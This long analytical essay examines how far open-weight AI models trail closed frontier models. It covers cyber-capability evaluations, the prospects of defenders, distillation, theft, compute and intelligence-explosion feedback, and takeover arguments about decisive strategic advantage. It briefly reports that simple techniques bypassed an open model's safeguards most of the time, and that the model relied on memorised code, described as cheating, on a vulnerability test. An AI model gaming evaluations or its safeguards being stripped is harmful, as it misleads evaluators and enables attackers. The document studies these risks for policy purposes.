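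Anyone could calculate the backward-looking gap on the day R1 came out, but the forward-looking gap could not be calculated in September because it depended on a model that DeepSeek had not yet released. Policymakers usually need the forward-looking gap. A government may want to know how soon anyone will be able to download a model as capable as today's best, but the published gaps of four, six or eight months are all backward-looking.

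### The link between the two gaps

Let L(t) be the leader's score on date t and F(t) the follower's. The backward-looking gap b(t) and the forward-looking gap f(t) are then the solutions of

L(t − b(t)) = F(t) and F(t + f(t)) = L(t).

Let u = t + f(t) be the date when the follower arrives at the leader's present score. On date u the follower has the score L(t), which the leader had on date t. The backward-looking gap on date u is therefore u − t, which is the same as f(t):

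f(t) = b(t + f(t)).

Today's forward-looking gap equals the backward-looking gap on the day the follower reaches the leader's present level. Today's measured gap, b(t), is therefore a good forecast only if the backward-looking gap is the same on that day as it is now.

Because real models improve in jumps, this rule applies to each score level separately. Followers took 256 days to reach GPT-5's level. Kimi K2.6, the first to reach it, had a time gap of only 153 days at release because it scored above that level. Gaps measured on release days therefore tend to understate how long followers take to reach a given level.

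### Followers that move at a different pace

The leader gained the present capability gap during the backward-looking time gap, and the follower has to gain the same points during the forward-looking one. Hence

forward-looking gap / backward-looking gap = leader's past pace / follower's future pace.

Take the average gap of 8 points that Epoch AI measured between open-weight and closed models in early 2026. If the leader gained those points at 15 a year, the backward-looking gap is 6.4 months. The wait depends on the follower:

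| Follower's future pace | Time until it reaches the leader's present level | Capability gap on that day, if the leader continues at 15 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 8 points a year | 12 months | 15 points |
| 10.5 points a year | 9.1 months | 11.4 points |
| 15 points a year | 6.4 months | 8 points |
| 30 points a year | 3.2 months | 4 points |

The leader's present level is a fixed target, so the leader's future pace doesn't affect how long the follower takes to reach it. That pace only affects how far ahead the leader will be by then. In the top row, the measured time gap grows from 6.4 months to 12 over the year. A forecast that the follower would reach that level in 6.4 months would have been 5.6 months too early.

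The open-weight record rose at a pace of 10.5 points a year between May 2025 and April 2026. At that pace, an open-weight model would reach GPT-5.4 Pro's level around 20 November 2026, seven months after Kimi K2.6 came out. The backward-looking gap of five months would have put the date at 20 September.

The same calculation works for measures that grow by doubling. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, applied METR's time-horizon method to cyber tasks. The firm found that the horizon had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024 and that open models trailed closed ones by about 5.7 months, which implies that open models could handle tasks about half as long. An open model whose horizon doubles at the same rate will need 5.7 months to reach the closed models' present level.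 If its horizon doubles at the slower average rate since 2019, it will need 9.8 months.

### Levels that the follower has not yet reached

Analysts who time the gap separately for each benchmark threshold will always have some unfinished measurements, because no open-weight model has passed those thresholds yet. If they group the measurements by starting date and leave out the unfinished ones, the recent gap will look too short.

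Suppose closed models pass one new threshold every month on each of two benchmarks. Open-weight models match them after 4 months on one benchmark and after 10 months on the other, so the average wait is 7 months. Of the thresholds that closed models passed in the last nine months, open-weight models have matched only some on the faster benchmark and none on the slower one. The average wait for those matched thresholds is 4 months.

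Grouping the clocks by the date when they stop removes this bias. Each month one 4-month clock and one 10-month clock stop, for an average of 7 months. But the resulting gap is backward-looking, and it can react to a change late and even in the wrong direction. If open-weight models start to need 14 months instead of 10 on the slower benchmark, the last 10-month clock stops 10 months after the change, and the first 14-month clock stops four months after that. During those four months, only 4-month clocks stop, so the measured average falls to 4 months although the true average wait has grown to 9.

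When a follower has not yet matched a level the leader has reached, we can count the time elapsed so far as a minimum wait. Medical researchers do the same with patients who are still alive at the end of a trial, keeping them in the calculation as people who survived at least that long. The daily time gap already does part of this, since it grows every day until a better follower appears.

### Cyber capability

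Governments closely follow the gap in cyber capability because a model that can find and exploit security flaws is useful to both attackers and defenders. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) measured the gap with two kinds of test.

One evaluation used 70 narrow tasks, each testing a specific skill. The easiest suit people with a technical background but little cyber experience, and the hardest suit specialists with more than ten years of it. Each model had five attempts per task. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well at every level of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

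AISI also used cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model must carry out a long attack by itself. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI's headline gap of four to seven months therefore applies to GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at the time. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse on this range than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not the leader on cyber even when it came out.

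AISI treats the cyber ranges as weaker evidence than the narrow tasks, because it has few of them and because they don't show why a model stalls. The model may lack the cyber skill for the next step, or it may be unable to keep a long plan going. AISI also made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated their abilities slightly.

In internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, AISI had found a gap of 6 to 10 months. The decline to 4 to 7 months is better evidence of a real change than a comparison between different evaluators would be, since AISI chose the 70 tasks to allow comparison with its older results. The decline also shows how a forecast that assumes a constant gap can fail. Adding 6 to 10 months to the February 2026 release of Claude Opus 4.6 would have predicted that an open-weight model would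 match it between August and December, but GLM-5.2 matched it on the narrow tasks in June.

### Preparation time

AISI describes the gap as "preparation time" for defenders. People who protect computer systems can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers can download a model with the same abilities and no working safeguards. (Preparation time also matters in arguments about the balance of power among developers.)

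Preparation time is a forward-looking gap. The four to seven months that AISI measured were the lengths of windows that had closed by the time GLM-5.2 came out, and defenders need to know the length of the windows that are still open. The length also differs from one defender to another:

preparation time = date of the open-weight match − date when the defender gets access to the leader.

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model with much stronger cyber abilities than its predecessors, on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from commercial release (Chmura, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, 2026). Selected defenders got access through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's analysis *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reports that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical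 software. A defender who got access to an equally good model two months later had two months less to prepare.

The developer of an open-weight model can lengthen the window a little by holding back the weights. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and said it would delay releasing the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). After release, safeguards add little time, because users can remove them and the developer can't recall the copies. In Fasano and colleagues' simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but never worked against safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic was comparing a rival's product with its own in these tests, but AISI also found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of earlier open-weight models.

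A weaker but cheaper model may become dangerous before its average score matches the leader's, because an attacker who needs only one success can try again after a failure. AISI estimates that a full-length run on a cyber range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. A model that succeeds in 10% of attempts has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries, if the attempts are independent and nobody notices the failures. However, AISI's ranges have no active defenders, so repeated attempts are safer for an attacker there than on a well-guarded network.

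### Forecasts for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

AISI warned that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the latest gains by frontier models. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, brought some of the largest gains in cyber capability AISI had seen since it began testing in 2023.

The warning follows from the difference between the two gaps. GLM-5.2 matched models from before these jumps, so its time gap doesn't include them. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that AISI's estimate of the doubling time for cyber capabilities fell from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months by February 2026. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then "substantially exceeded" the faster trend. Open-weight developers would have to make a similar jump to match them after the usual delay.

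If the delay did stay constant, the published gaps would imply these dates for an open-weight match with Mythos Preview:

| Time gap | Source | Forecast date |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | AISI's narrow tasks, 2026 | 7 August 2026 |
| 5.7 months | Lyptus Research, April 2026 | late September 2026 |
| 7 months | AISI's cyber ranges, 2026 | 7 November 2026 |
| 6 to 10 months | AISI's tests through most of 2025 | 7 October 2026 to 7 February 2027 |

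The dates for GPT-5.5 are about two weeks later. SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming* reports Anthropic's own forecast that many other companies would develop models of Mythos's class within six to twelve months. That forecast includes closed models, so it isn't an estimate of how long defenders have before such a model is free to download.

### Whether an open-weight model has caught up

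The first serious candidate was Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on 16 July. UK AISI and CAISI found that it reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It scored 32% on a test of developing exploits (ways of using a security flaw), compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 did not achieve the most severe outcome on any of the 41 tasks, while the most capable models achieved it on an average of 20.

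Even so, Kimi K3 completed the whole range in one of its ten attempts. An early version of Mythos Preview had completed it in three of ten, and a later version in six of ten. If a single completion is the threshold, an open-weight developer matched Mythos Preview 100 days after its announcement, but Kimi K3 was still far short of the average number of steps that the best models completed. Ten attempts are also too few to clearly distinguish Kimi K3 from the early version of Mythos Preview by completions alone, since a model with a true success rate of 30% would succeed at most once in ten attempts about 15% of the time. They are enough to distinguish it from the later version, since a model with a 60% success rate would do that badly only about 0.2% of the time.

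GLM-5.3 came closer in August. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports Z.ai's own figures comparing it with Mythos 5, a newer model than Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 scored slightly higher at finding vulnerabilities (84.5% to 83.8%) but much lower at developing exploits (54.4% to 78.0%). In a timed test of exploit development, it completed 130 tasks to Mythos 5's 247. A forecast for "cyber capability" therefore has to specify which ability it covers. Drew Dennison, chief technology officer of the security company Semgrep, made the same distinction in July, telling SC Media that GLM-5.2 had beaten Claude models at detecting one common type of flaw but that no open-weight model was close to Mythos at turning flaws into working exploits.

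By late September, Fasano and colleagues had written that models similar to Mythos Preview "have now arrived", and named GLM-5.3. If they are right, the forward-looking gap on 7 April was 129 days (4.2 months) measured to the announcement of GLM-5.3, or 143 days measured to the release of its weights, if they came out two weeks later as planned. Both figures are near the lower end of AISI's range. However, Anthropic is a competitor that had argued for restricting such models, and saying that both models are strong at building exploits does not show that they are equally strong.

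Barry gives a longer gap. On Epoch AI's cyber version of the ECI, GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model and scored where the closed frontier had been 6 to 7 months earlier. What this implies about Mythos Preview depends on the starting date. Counting back from GLM-5.3's announcement gives mid-January to mid-February 2026, well before Mythos Preview. Counting back from the finding's publication on 16 October gives mid-March to mid-April, which includes Mythos Preview's announcement on 7 April. Even if the closed frontier passed GLM-5.3's score on exactly that day, Mythos Preview might have exceeded the score, perhaps by a wide margin. Both ranges end before GPT-5.5's release in late April.

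Irregular, a company that tests the cyber abilities of AI models, ran GLM-5.3 through 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. The model completed three of them at least once, Irregular's best result for an open-weight model, according to *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026). Irregular had seen a similar progression in closed models, starting with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, about eight months before GLM-5.3.

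Irregular's other tests are a reason for caution when two models score equally on finding vulnerabilities. Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that testers had added to open-source code. In about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model had drawn on code memorised in training. Closed models did this too, so memorisation doesn't necessarily favour the follower, but two models with equal scores may differ in how well they find flaws in code they have never seen.

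None of these evaluations, the latest from 30 October, shows an open-weight model matching both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 across cyber tasks. By that date, Mythos Preview's lead had reached 206 days, or 6.8 months, on any ability that open-weight models had not yet matched, so defenders who had access from the start will have at least that long to prepare for those abilities. For some individual abilities, the time to prepare has already run out or nearly run out. Epoch AI reported on 29 October that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes into working exploits before users received the update, and defenders have to deal with that whether or not the model equals Mythos Preview.

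Kimi K3.1 Pro, from November, is a stronger candidate, because the closed model it matched in Raschka's comparison is almost five months newer than Mythos Preview. But Raschka's index doesn't measure cyber skill separately, and GLM-5.3 shows that an open-weight model can match the leaders at finding flaws but remain far behind at exploiting them.

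## What makes a time lead hold, grow or shrink

Adding today's time gap to a release date gives a good forecast only if the gap stays constant, and so far it hasn't. Epoch AI compared American and Chinese models on the ECI from 2023 onwards and found that the gap averaged seven months but ranged from four to 14 months.

Arguments about who will dominate AI often assume that the gap in time stays constant. Some forecasters draw the follower's curve as a copy of the leader's, moved a few months to the right, and have both curves rise steeply once AI automates AI research. The gap in capability then becomes enormous, and the forecasters conclude that the leader will probably end up in control. Critics object that the chart doesn't justify keeping the lead the same in months while everything else speeds up. Whether the assumption is reasonable depends on where the lead comes from.

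### Private and shared ideas

A simple model treats research as a search for ideas by several projects. Each project can keep a new idea to itself or share it with everyone. The more ideas a project can use, the faster it finds others.

Suppose that every project keeps its ideas to itself. The leader has more ideas, so it finds new ones faster, and its lead in ideas grows. Its lead in time stays the same, because the follower goes through the same stages at the same speeds, only later. Similarly, if two identical cars enter a motorway three seconds apart, the distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car passes every signpost three seconds after the first.

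If most ideas are public, however, faster general progress shortens the time lead, because the leader and follower both speed up and the follower covers nearly the same gap in less time. A leader with 30 private ideas is three years ahead of a follower that gains 10 ideas a year, but less than four months ahead of one that gains 100 a year.

The leader also adds to its private stock of ideas, but perhaps too slowly to matter. Suppose it gains 100 ideas a year, keeps 10 and shares 90. After a year its private stock has grown from 30 ideas to 40, which the follower would need 5.3 months to match. The leader would need 270 to be three years ahead again, and going from 30 to 270 would take 24 years.

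If the total stock of ideas grows by doubling, the lead settles at a fixed number of doublings. Let p be the share of the leader's ideas that it keeps private, and suppose that the follower has only the public ones. The follower then has to multiply its stock by 1/(1 − p) to reach the leader's present level, so

time lead = doubling time × log2(1/(1 − p)).

| Share of ideas the leader keeps private | Time lead if ideas double every 12 months | Time lead if ideas double every 3 months |
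|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.8 months | 2 weeks |
| 30% | 6.2 months | 1.5 months |
| 50% | 12 months | 3 months |

A fixed lead in months is therefore a natural assumption when rivals each do all their own research, but a poor one when they rely mostly on shared research and progress is accelerating. AI developers fall between these cases, since they read the same academic papers but also keep data and algorithms secret. A leader could keep its time lead even if progress became ten times faster, provided it kept a much larger share of its discoveries private than before.

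### Copying an advance

A follower can catch up even if the leader doesn't publish its ideas. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho examines whether developers with a tenth of the leaders' computing power can make up the difference by copying. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, several other developers produced their own within months, sometimes with several times less training compute. Rivals may benefit partly from learning that something is possible, because they then know where to put their effort.

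Copying still takes time. Even a developer that knew exactly how a rival's new model worked might need three months to train its own, and the rival would keep improving in the meantime. In practice, the copier also has to find out which methods work. Ho notes that the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax spend much more computing power on experiments than on final training runs, so copying hasn't replaced their own research.

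A follower that copies each advance lags by the wait for the leader's release, plus the time to work out the method, plus the time to train a model. These delays are probably the best reason to expect a roughly constant time gap, because they don't have to shorten when the leader starts gaining more points a month. But the lag could shrink if AI tools speed up the copying too, or if training becomes more efficient.

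The lag also depends on how new the leader's method is. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, describes the gap between open-weight and closed models as a cycle. It divides the history of language models into three eras, in which progress came first from larger training runs, then from reasoning, and then from models that act as agents. In its account, one leading developer jumped ahead at the start of each era, and the others closed the gap as they worked out what it had done. If this is right, a follower's average lag over several years combines long lags early in each era with short ones later, and a forecast made late in an era will underestimate the lag after the next jump.

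A source of ideas narrows the gap only if the follower gains more from it than the leader does. Researchers who change employers carry knowledge with them, but this doesn't always help the follower. Some move from OpenAI to smaller companies such as Mistral AI in France, while others leave universities for the richest developers. The leaders attract researchers with higher pay. By Ho's figures, junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Open publication also helps the leaders, since they can read everything that open-weight developers release.

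### Learning from the leader's models

Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, more clearly favours followers, because the leader has no stronger model to learn from. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models. Ho estimates that MiniMax may have obtained about 100 billion tokens (fragments of text) from Claude, while around 4 billion have been enough to distil DeepSeek-R1.

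Distillation transfers some skills better than others. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into Alibaba's smaller Qwen models, a version with 7 billion parameters scored 92.8% on a mathematics benchmark, close to R1's 97.3%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, it scored 49.1%, compared with R1's 71.5%. How far a distilled model seems to trail the leader can therefore depend heavily on the test. Reasoning across many kinds of task usually also requires large-scale reinforcement learning. Ho guesses that distillation reduces the computing power a follower needs severalfold, but not tenfold.

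A follower might also use the leader's model to do AI research. If a leader uses one model to build a better one, and that one to build a third, a rival with access to the third could use it to build a fourth without repeating the earlier steps. Self-improving AI would then help everyone with access to it, and a fast follower could even overtake the leader.

This works only if the leader sells access to a model that can do AI research well. The leader could keep its best model for internal use and sell weaker or more specialised ones. It could also limit how much outsiders use the model, which would matter if automated research takes a lot of computing power. OpenAI already hides most of the raw reasoning of its reasoning models, which makes them harder to copy. Even a leader that sells every model has each one in-house for some time before its rivals get it. But withholding a model reduces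 sales, which help to pay for chips, and Amodei believes that Anthropic lost part of its lead by keeping Mythos back.

Theft would get around these defences. A rival that stole a model's parameters would immediately match the leader's finished model, provided it had the chips to run it. The effect of repeated theft depends on how often it happens. If a follower did no research but stole all of the leader's work every 12 months, its time gap would climb from zero to 12 months and then drop back, averaging six months however fast the leader progressed. The average capability gap would be 7.5 points if the leader gained 15 points a year, and 75 points if it gained 150.

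AI could make theft more frequent by helping hackers, which is one of the critics' main reasons for expecting time leads to shrink as AI improves. But leaks, spying and job changes depend partly on people, so they may not speed up as much as research does. In that case, theft would keep the gap in months roughly constant but let the gap in capability grow. Which effect is larger depends on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more, which is still unknown.

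### Computing power

Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as Z.ai and MiniMax combined. Developers use most of their computing power for experiments, so a company with more of it can test more ideas as well as train larger models. Some inventions, including the Transformer (the design behind today's language models), also save a larger share of computing power in large training runs than in small ones.

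A disadvantage in computing power can be converted into months in the same way as a lead in task length:

time gap = log(ratio of computing power) / log(yearly growth factor).

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* gives rough annual growth factors. Hardware improvements give developers 1.4 times as much computing per dollar each year, better algorithms make each unit of computing go 2.8 times as far, and the largest developers' spending grows about 3.6-fold. Together, these multiply the leader's effective computing power by 14 each year. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the leader's effective computing power is 10.5 months behind. If distillation recovers a factor of three, the lag shrinks to five and a half months.

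That is close to the published gaps, but the agreement could be luck. The spending trend comes from models released between 2010 and 2022, and Ho's "several times" is vague. The remaining gap would be 7.3 months if the recovered factor were two, and one month if it were eight.

For the time gap to stay constant, the formula requires both the ratio between the two sides' computing power and their shared growth rate to stay the same. If growth fell from 14-fold to fourfold a year, a tenfold disadvantage in computing power would mean a lag of 20 months instead of 10.5, even though neither side had gained on the other.

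The overall ratio of American to Chinese developers' computing power may change. Ho thinks it hasn't changed much so far, which would help explain why capability gaps haven't either, but he calls this a weak guess because data on total budgets are scarce. American companies are building data centres that cost tens of billions of dollars each, while export controls limit China's supply of advanced chips. Chinese developers can still smuggle chips, rent computing power abroad or wait for Chinese manufacturers to improve. Ho thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much within two or three years and is less sure about what happens after that.

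### AI that speeds up its own developer's research

A leader that uses its models to do AI research could turn a small lead into faster progress. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) analyses how this could happen even without new chips. If AI systems could do all the work of AI researchers, their developer could run far more of them than there are leading human researchers today, so progress would speed up at once.

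Whether progress would then keep accelerating depends on the balance between two effects. Better software makes the automated researchers more productive, but people find the easy improvements first, so each further improvement takes more work. Forethought estimates this balance from the record of human research. The efficiency of AI software has doubled about every six months, a compromise between estimates of eight months for training language models and about four for running them. The research effort behind this progress has probably grown more slowly. If that relationship continues once AI supplies the effort, each round of improvement will more than offset the extra difficulty of the next.

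Forethought recognises two obstacles. A fixed stock of chips limits the number of experiments, and training each new generation could take months. Efficiency gains could ease both by reducing the compute each experiment needs and shortening training runs, but this argument extends past trends to conditions nobody has observed.

An intelligence explosion doesn't by itself lengthen a time lead. If two identical developers automate their research four months apart, the leader may become vastly more capable in those four months, but the follower goes through the same explosion four months later. The time lead grows only if the follower goes through it more slowly, for instance because it has fewer chips to run automated researchers on. If the follower moves at half the leader's speed, then after a year of automated research it reaches the stage the leader reached in six months, and the gap has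 grown from four months to ten.

How much a lead matters also depends on how long training holds up each new generation. A four-month lead is little more than one generation if each takes three months to train, but it could be more than a dozen generations if training takes a week.

There is little evidence yet that AI's help with research is widening one developer's lead over the others. In April 2026, Epoch AI described the research gains from AI as perhaps noticeable but not "game-changing", and expected that to change within a few years. METR's estimate of the recent speed-up is higher for Anthropic alone than for all developers together, but both estimates are so uncertain that the difference could be noise. A faster trend in scores also doesn't show how much of the speed-up came from AI and how much from extra chips or staff.

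### When a lead feeds on itself

Economic feedback could make a lead grow even without an intelligence explosion. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, models a leading and a following economy. A decisive economic advantage is a lead that reinforces itself until the follower can no longer restore the balance.

The simplest version of the model, after any initial head start has faded, has two gaps. One is in the quality of AI technology and the other is in deployment, meaning how widely each economy uses AI:

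yearly change in technology gap = a × technology gap + β × deployment gap

yearly change in deployment gap = ρ × technology gap + b × deployment gap

The number a is negative if technology spreads to the follower and positive if better AI helps its owner build still better AI. A value of −0.14, for example, would halve the technology gap every five years if nothing else affected it. The number b is the equivalent for deployment. β measures how much the leader learns from using AI more widely, and ρ measures how strongly better technology encourages wider use.

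Both gaps shrink to zero only if

a + b < 0 and a × b > β × ρ.

Suppose that a and b are both −0.2, so each gap would halve in about three and a half years by itself. If β and ρ are both 0.1, a × b (0.04) is larger than β × ρ (0.01), so the follower catches up. If β and ρ are both 0.9, β × ρ rises to 0.81, which is larger than a × b, so the gaps grow. Technology spreads equally fast in both cases, but in the second the leader learns from its customers faster than its knowledge leaks.

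The full model also includes chips and capital. A chip shortage slows the leader's deployment, which at first helps the follower. But the leader earns more, so it can buy more chips, deploy more AI, learn from that use and earn still more. The shortage can eventually protect the leader, because the poorer economy can't afford to expand as quickly.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with parameters drawn at random from wide ranges. The two economies converged in about a fifth of them. In about half, the leader's income per person reached at least 100 times the follower's within 20 years. Self-improving AI (a positive value of a) was present in 96% of these extreme cases. The loop through income and chips accounted for nearly all the rest, and the loop between learning and deployment produced only two on its own.

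These shares aren't probabilities of what will happen, because they depend on the range Sytsma chose for a. Sytsma drew a evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so more than 60% of the simulations had self-improving AI by assumption. The upper limit of 0.50 comes from Forethought's figures for the speed of software progress, combined with the assumptions that half of software progress matters for overall quality and that a quarter of the leader's speed-up never reaches the follower. The simulations also keep the strength of feedback constant however wide the gap becomes. Sytsma notes that if followers tried harder to catch up as they fell further behind, a gap that would otherwise grow forever could instead become very large but stay finite.

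Extending the head start from three months to 24 left the share of converging simulations at about a fifth. It raised the share of extreme cases, from 46% to 62% when investment responded quickly to higher productivity. In this model, a longer head start makes an already growing lead larger but doesn't turn a shrinking lead into a growing one.

The model measures all gaps as ratios, so a gap can diverge in Sytsma's sense without the lead growing in months. Suppose that, as with the identical cars, each economy's technology improves at a rate proportional to its own level on the model's logarithmic scale. Then a is positive and the model diverges, but the follower stays exactly as many months behind as it was at the start. The simulations track only the gaps, not each side's level of technology, so they can't show whether the time lead grows, holds or shrinks.

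### A follower on a fixed budget

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* comes to a more hopeful conclusion for followers, even for one whose budget never grows. In its main equation a model's prediction error falls towards a floor as training compute C rises:

error = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7.

The follower still benefits from better chips and algorithms, so its effective computing power grows 3.9-fold a year, compared with 14-fold for the leader. If each starts with the paper's budget of $1,000, the difference between their errors peaks at 0.20 after a little over three years and falls to 0.09 after ten years. But the time gap grows by almost six months a year, reaching 4.8 years at the ten-year mark.

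The timing of the peak depends on how quickly returns diminish. With an older estimate, in which error falls more slowly as computing power grows, it comes after about ten years instead of three. The paper also assumes that all developers benefit equally from better algorithms, and that models keep learning to predict the same body of human text. It says its conclusion may not hold for models that learn from trial and error or from data they generate themselves. This is a serious limitation because those methods have become central since reasoning models appeared. Direct competition is another exception, because a tiny difference in skill can decide who wins.

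*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include all three researchers behind the earlier paper, extends the argument to other measures of capability. If a measure has a maximum, such as 100% on a benchmark, the leader and a fixed-budget follower always converge on it eventually. If it has no maximum, they converge only if it grows extremely slowly, more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of computing power.

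The gap between two models can shrink on one measure of a skill while it grows on another. Suppose a task consists of many independent steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that makes a mistake on 1% of steps has an even chance of finishing a task of about 69 steps. A model that makes a mistake on 0.1% of steps has the same chance with about 693 steps. The difference in error rates is less than one percentage point, but the second model can do tasks ten times as long. As both models improve, the difference in error rates shrinks towards zero, while the ratio between task lengths can keep growing.

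The ECI behaves more like task length than an error rate, because it has no maximum and rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of computing power. If 8 points correspond to about seven times the computing power, a follower with a fixed budget would fall another 5 points behind each year.

Secret methods would weaken the follower's position further. Fogelson and colleagues argue that the leader and follower still converge on measures with a maximum, as long as some progress in hardware or algorithms reaches everyone, but that this could take much longer. Likewise, they argue that on such measures export controls on chips would delay a rival but not hold it back permanently.

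The model assumes a fixed budget, which few serious competitors keep, so it describes hobbyists and small organisations better than it does Moonshot or DeepSeek. Even hobbyists and small organisations may be less far behind than the model suggests, because they can use AI models that richer developers have trained. In August 2025 Epoch AI reported that models small enough to run on consumer graphics chips matched frontier performance within a year.

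### Open-weight models in 2023 and 2026

The frontier's pace on the ECI nearly doubled in 2024, which allows a rough test of the fixed-lag assumption. If a follower's lag in months stayed constant, its gap in points should have almost doubled.

| Date | Leader | Open-weight model | Capability gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 July 2023 | GPT-4 (126.0) | Llama 2-70B (113.1) | 12.8 points |
| 20 July 2023 | GPT-4 (126.0) | Stable Beluga 2 (116.4) | 9.6 points |
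| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro (159.4) | Kimi K2.6 (151.6) | 7.8 points |

All the scores come from the May 2026 edition of Epoch AI's index. Meta released Llama 2-70B on 18 July 2023, and two days later Stability AI's Stable Beluga 2 cut the gap from 12.8 points to 9.6. If the time lag had stayed constant as the pace rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year, those gaps would have grown to 24 and 18 points. The actual gap in April 2026 was less than half of either projection.

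The simplest explanation is that the time gap shrank. Rate division gives a gap of 14 to 19 months in July 2023 and six months in April 2026. This comparison holds even if ECI points aren't worth the same in both years, because stretching one part of the scale would change the gap and the pace there in the same proportion.

But the 2023 figure is not very reliable. The index scores two versions of GPT-4 separately, and the June 2023 version scored only 121.8, 4.2 points below the March one. Stable Beluga 2 was 5.4 points behind the June version. If the lag had stayed constant, that gap would have grown to about 10 points in 2026, which is not far from the actual 7.8 and even closer to the 10.7 in the September edition of the index. GPT-4 was also an unusually large jump, and July 2023 was only four months after its release, so few followers had had time to respond.

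The time followers took to reach particular models is better evidence, since it doesn't require an estimate of the pace. Open-weight developers took about 14 months to come close to GPT-4, just over four months to match o1-preview on several benchmarks, and more than eight months to pass GPT-5. The lag was shorter after 2023 but didn't shrink steadily. The three waits fit SemiAnalysis's cycles only loosely, because o1-preview began the reasoning era but had the shortest wait.

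None of this shows which force was responsible. The speed-up in 2024 coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which rivals copied quickly, and with wider use of distillation. The followers also changed. Meta, an American company with enormous computing resources, made the best-known open-weight models in 2023, while Chinese companies made most of the best ones in 2026. Meta has since moved towards closed releases and Alibaba has shown signs of doing the same, but Baidu opened its models after DeepSeek's success. One company's decision to publish or withhold its parameters can change the lag of open-weight models by months without changing what any developer can build.

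## Which unit matters for whether power stays spread among many developers

Most published estimates put the best open-weight models four to eight months behind the best closed ones. People often cite such figures as evidence for multipolarity, in which several developers, countries or AI systems hold comparable power. They reason that rivals a few months apart must have nearly equal systems, and that the owner of a slightly better one could not overpower all the others and would not have time to do so before they caught up. Nobody would then gain a decisive strategic advantage, which Nick Bostrom describes in *Superintelligence* (2014) as a lead large enough for complete world domination.

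*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) gives a fuller version of this view before arguing against it. In that version, sudden jumps in technology are rare, and no single project can out-invent the rest of the world. Trade and theft spread each advance, so the leader always faces rivals that are only slightly less powerful and can form coalitions against it.

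The argument uses the lead in months to support two claims, and either could be true without the other. The first is that rivals have nearly equal systems, which can be checked only by using the pace of progress to convert the months into capability. The second is that the leader has no time to turn its advantage into control, which depends on whether doing so would take longer than the lead lasts.

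### Overpowering rivals on a given day

The outcome of a direct contest depends on what each side can do at the time. How long ago the leader was at the follower's level is only indirect evidence of how much their capabilities differ.

Kokotajlo expresses that difference as a chess-style rating. A country rated 400 points above another would win a war between them about 90% of the time. He roughly guesses that the Axis powers of 1941 rated about 300 points below the rest of the world combined, which would have given them a 15% chance of winning. A gap in ECI points can't replace such a rating, because nobody knows how many ECI points it takes to change the outcome of a conflict.

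Economic output is another unit that matters. In the comments on *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, the AI researcher Paul Christiano considered a team with a budget of a billion dollars. If its productivity rose a thousandfold, it would still be smaller than the world's militaries, and a ten-thousandfold rise would give it only a modest fraction of world output. At 15 ECI points a year, a four-month lead is 5 points, which once corresponded roughly to a doubling of the length of task a model can complete. Task length isn't the same as productivity, but a factor of two is so far below a thousand that, by this measure, a four-month lead at today's pace supports multipolarity.

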